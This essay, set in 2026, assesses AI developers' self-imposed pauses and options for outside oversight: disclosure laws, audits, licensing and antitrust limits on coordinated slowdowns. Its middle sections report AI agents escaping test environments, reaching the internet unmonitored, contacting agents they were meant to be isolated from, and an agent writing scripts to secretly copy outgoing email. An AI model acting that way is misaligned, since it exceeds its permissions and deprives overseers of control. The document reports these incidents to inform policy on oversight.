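Developers also interrupted their own work several times in 2026, which companies acting only for profit would have been reluctant to do.

| What the company did | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Was the problem already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shut down the model that led the attack, July | The Hugging Face attack | Still off in late August | Yes |
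| OpenAI paused some training, August | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments, August | Probably its three breaches | Several weeks for the training environments | Yes |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | No |
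| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worrying internal tests | Unknown | No |

Axios reported the length of the August pause, and Anthropic described its own measures in a post on 31 August. Neither company has quantified its losses. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year. It could keep selling its existing models throughout, and it began releasing Astra between the two pauses. The August pause probably overlapped with Anthropic's, which would have reduced OpenAI's losses, since a company falls behind less when a close rival is also holding back.

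The companies took the first three measures in the table after the public knew that something had gone wrong. By then they had regulators and customers to reassure, so pausing may have harmed them less than continuing. OpenAI still went further than it had to, since it could have fixed the closed environment and kept training, much as it had resumed testing on 7 July.

The September pause is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI later said that it paused training because a research model had used a configuration error to get onto the internet, which no outsider had exposed. The pause looked like a response to bad publicity because OpenAI announced it hours after the disclosure about government websites, but it had begun several days earlier. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days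 after the pause began, so the pause must have started around 20 September.

This time staff noticed the problem and acted on it. In June, they had seen more alarming behaviour and let it continue.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back before it had hurt anyone outside the company. The original Astra was still on the market, so OpenAI gave up an improvement rather than its best source of revenue. By November there were also reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been delayed, though Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI had not confirmed any connection between that delay and the incidents.

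Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* complains that AI companies routinely call for a slower pace but "never seem to follow through themselves". OpenAI's record since July makes "never" unfair. But both times it acted before outsiders knew of the problem came after the most embarrassing incident in its history, while journalists, officials and rivals were watching it closely. Before Hugging Face went public, the longest OpenAI was known to have interrupted its hacking tests was about two days. It is still unclear how much of the new caution will last once that attention fades.

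### Since October

OpenAI prepared for its October restart much more carefully than for the one in July. Before resuming training, it had teams of agents try to break out of its new closed environments. OpenAI admitted in a statement quoted by The Tribune that the agents escaped from test environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. It fixed the flaws they had used and told the makers of the affected software. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on.

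This was a good use of the pause. It also means the environment was still insecure in September, two months after OpenAI started rebuilding it.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained on 23 October how the company had strengthened the environment. The company said only that its testers had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing, so routes that are difficult or that the monitors would notice may remain. An honest company probably could not promise more, but safety then depends on someone responding when the monitors raise an alarm.

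METR and Redwood Research published the results of a separate pilot review on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

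On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier, after its context was reset, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions from outsiders, but says it isn't sure. OpenAI could easily have kept the incident private, since the agent sent no email, but it disclosed the incident before it could explain the cause.

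## Whether outside oversight would do better

OpenAI told the public about the agent's email scripts voluntarily, and nobody outside the company could have ordered it to stop the test during the attack on Hugging Face. Outside oversight could change both. The options below are ordered by how much control they take from a developer.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What happens to a company that defies them | Who has the expertise |
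|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Read its safety rules and some of its test results | Fines | The company |
| Required audits | Check whether it follows its rules | Fines, a bad report | Audit firms, most of them new to this work |
| Embedded evaluators | Watch training and testing from the inside | Bad publicity, unless a law adds more | A few specialist groups such as METR |
| Licensing | Block a release | It can't legally sell the model | An agency that would have to recruit from developers |
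| Agreed limits on pace | Hold every participant to the same speed | Whatever the agreement says, or rivals speed up too | The companies and whoever checks on them |
| Public project | Decide what to build | The government replaces the managers | Scientists whom the government hires |

Governments can combine these arrangements, and some have started to. Disclosure laws are in force, Illinois has passed an audit law, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators. No American agency can require a licence yet.

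### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers may not punish employees who work on serious risks for reporting a danger to the authorities.

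SB 53 makes the promises in a company's framework enforceable, but the company still writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to report accidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and property damage counts only if it reaches $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and probably did far less damage than that.

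OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either side of whether the attack met these conditions, so the law may not have covered the most serious accident of 2026, even though it was written for accidents of this kind. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November relied on older laws.

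The public also learns less than the state does. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information about them once a year, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the public will get a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate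 Frontier AI*). Because developers sell the same models across the country, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' laws to work as a national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a maker to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

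For any company large enough, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. The maximum Illinois fine is about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that it has to pay, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose an early release is worth $500 million and the chance of paying is 50%. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion, which is a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion. That is enough, provided the chance of paying is above about 42%.

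Violations also bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so the American laws may deter companies more than the fines alone would. But the laws work mainly by embarrassing companies, and some companies care about that less than others.

Officials can also investigate under older laws. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, told Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Investigators can compel a company to hand over documents, which no safety index or campaign group can do. But they usually start after the harm has occurred, and they have to find a violation of an existing law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also has a role in helping the companies his agency is investigating to succeed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)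 lists him among the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026 to keep America ahead in AI.

### Who chooses the auditor

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is voluntary, although the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

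Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired by the end of December could therefore have no standards to audit against for the first month.

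Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, though her firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors. California has begun to address the question with laws, signed in October, that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

Qualifications may matter less than who hires the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors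 were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

Illinois and the White House accord both let the company choose its auditor. Banning auditors from owning shares in a developer doesn't remove the temptation auditors faced in Gujarat to please the customer and keep the contract. A state agency could fix this fairly cheaply by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

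Even an honest auditor can only check what the law specifies. In Illinois, that is whether a developer complied with its own framework, so a company with weak rules could pass easily. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model will behave well in an untested situation.

A yearly audit may also come too late. OpenAI's models went from a High to a Critical rating for hacking in about seven months. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei proposed in his September essay, would see such a change as it happened.

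In their reviews at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research uncovered weaknesses but saw only what the company let them see. Evaluators who need a company to invite them back also have a reason to soften their criticism. A law could give them a right of access and a duty to report to an agency, so that a company could not shut them out for finding something embarrassing.

### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft

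The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-policing that worked. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, grade each plant. INPO shares the grades privately among the chief executives, who dislike ranking last among their peers. Another serious accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry, so careful operators had good reason to put pressure on careless ones.

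Peer pressure wasn't always enough. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while its managers made few changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top managers left. Nuclear companies listened to INPO partly because the regulator could close their plants.

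AI developers also depend on one another's reputations, as the political reaction to Hugging Face showed. But American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and inspectors from one would learn valuable secrets at the other. A body like INPO would probably need neutral inspectors, which would make it more expensive and less able to use peer pressure.

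The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. Its American trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but in the 1990s no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

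Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the emissions that American plants have to report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. In data from 1987 to 1996, members of the program improved more slowly than non-members.

Companies chose whether to join, so this doesn't prove that the programme made its members pollute more. But King and Lenox found no sign that it helped. They suggest, plausibly, that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants. The White House accord has the same weakness, since a company that hires a lenient auditor can still call itself a signatory.

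A regulator with legal powers can fail too. Amodei wants to model an AI agency on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight control software, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

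An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate certification to developers, because they understand their models best and employ most of the experts. Boeing's own employees did the certifying, so the crashes are hardly an argument for leaving it to the company. But they suggest that a licence can reassure the public without making anything safer. To refuse a licence sensibly, an agency first needs enough engineers of its own to notice when a developer leaves something out.

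### Staff, money and lobbyists

Most governments don't have the engineers to test the strongest models. Chatham House reports that agencies can't hire enough technical staff and lack the computers for such tests, so they rely on what developers choose to tell them. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years. By comparison, one industry estimate puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026 alone.

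An inspector doesn't need to build a model to examine one, so the comparison is a little unfair. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack learned a lot in six days, once OpenAI let them read the records. This suggests that access is at least as scarce as money, and a legislature can grant access without spending much. Expertise costs more, because an agency has to compete with employers who can make researchers rich.

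The concern that industry lobbying would weaken outside oversight is harder to dismiss. According to Chatham House, the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. In Washington, a draft order in May 2026 would have asked developers to give the government 90 days' access to advanced models before release. The scheme in the order Trump signed in June is voluntary and asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to opposition from the industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks.

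Large developers may also lobby for rules that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process would require, while start-ups don't.

All this makes public rules worse than they could be, but it doesn't make private ones better. A company can weaken its own framework without lobbying anyone, but to weaken a law it has to persuade officials, usually with opponents watching. Journalists could at least compare the May draft with the June order.

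Some officials think too much law is the bigger danger. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, warned in November that "535 legislators" might write rules that "could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). His force has so far taken a gentler approach. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

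### When the state wants fewer limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a government being less cautious than an AI company. People who propose a regulator usually assume that the government will be the more cautious of the two.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). After the talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026, which let him exclude its products from defence contracts.

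Anthropic challenged both designations and won only against the first. A federal court in California threw it out in August because the statute concerned sabotage by adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The law in that case covers disruption by "any person", and the majority held that the person need not intend harm. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice. Anthropic has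 challenged the ruling.

The department had a serious argument, because a commander can't rely on software that may stop following instructions in the middle of a fight. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The democratic objection to companies setting terms for the public also applies here.

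But the department could have simply bought another company's model. Instead it used a power meant to protect the supply chain, and contractors that used Claude for defence work had to worry about their own contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use this power against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way. A developer that wants to keep a safeguard therefore has to consider what it might lose.

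State safety laws would not necessarily help. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so such a contract could in principle override a promise that the state would otherwise enforce. The law also doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk.

The same administration pressed for more caution that summer, when it restricted or delayed the release of new models because of their hacking abilities. It wanted limits on how others could use a model, but not on its own lawful uses.

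A licensing agency would worsen this conflict, since an official who can refuse a licence can also ask for something in return for granting it. Congress could reduce the danger by keeping the agency separate from the Department of War, giving its head a fixed term, and making it publish reasons for its decisions that a court can review. The California ruling shows that courts can stop some abuses, although it came more than five months after the designation.

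This risk would be greatest in a public project. If the government built the most capable models itself, no shareholder would profit from rushing, and voters could at least replace the people in charge. But the government would be developer, customer and regulator at once, and it would still be racing other countries. It would also need a huge amount of money. Chatham House reports that Altman expects a single training run to eventually cost as much as $100 billion. California's plans are far more modest. SB 53 provides for a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds the work.

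### Slowing down alone and together

In the earlier example, a company that waited while its rival released got −1, but both companies got 6 if both waited. Employees of several leading developers, including senior staff, described the same problem in their July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

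Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* took up the idea in September and proposed that companies coordinate. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, alleging an illegal agreement. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", which they say gives subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

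Under American competition law, a company may decide by itself to make less of something, or to make it later, but rivals who agree to do so may be breaking the law even if they mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence, holding that rivals can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public. If AI developers agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous, their defence would sound much like the engineers'.

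The companies have other defences. Praising an essay on social media isn't obviously an agreement, and companies are generally free to jointly ask the government for regulation. Sharing safety tests would be easier to justify than limiting how fast anyone may train, because the companies would still compete to build better models.

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could begin without one, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He is right about steps each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but it would be wiser to wait before agreeing to a joint limit on speed. Officials can promise not to sue, but that wouldn't stop subscribers like these four from suing, so the companies would probably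 need an act of Congress.

The plaintiffs' suspicion is reasonable even for someone who wants a slowdown. A pact among the leading developers could protect their position as well as the public, since no member would have to fear falling behind. A pact made in good faith would limit dangerous work, leave prices and ordinary products alone, let outsiders check compliance, and admit any developer that accepted the terms.

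That last condition is a problem for Amodei's version. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that he also wrote in his essay of slowing China's progress and widening America's lead. The Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese developers have little reason to join an agreement designed to keep them behind, and if they stay out and catch up, the members will be in the same position as the company that waited alone.

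Members would also have to know that the others had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, and developers can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Evaluators inside every participating company could report on its progress, which gives rivals a reason to want them apart from testing particular models.

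A law that set the same limit for every developer would deal with the legal problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring with one another. It would also carry penalties, so a careful company would not have to rely on its rivals' promises. Only a government can pass such a law, and Trump responded to the September proposals by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".
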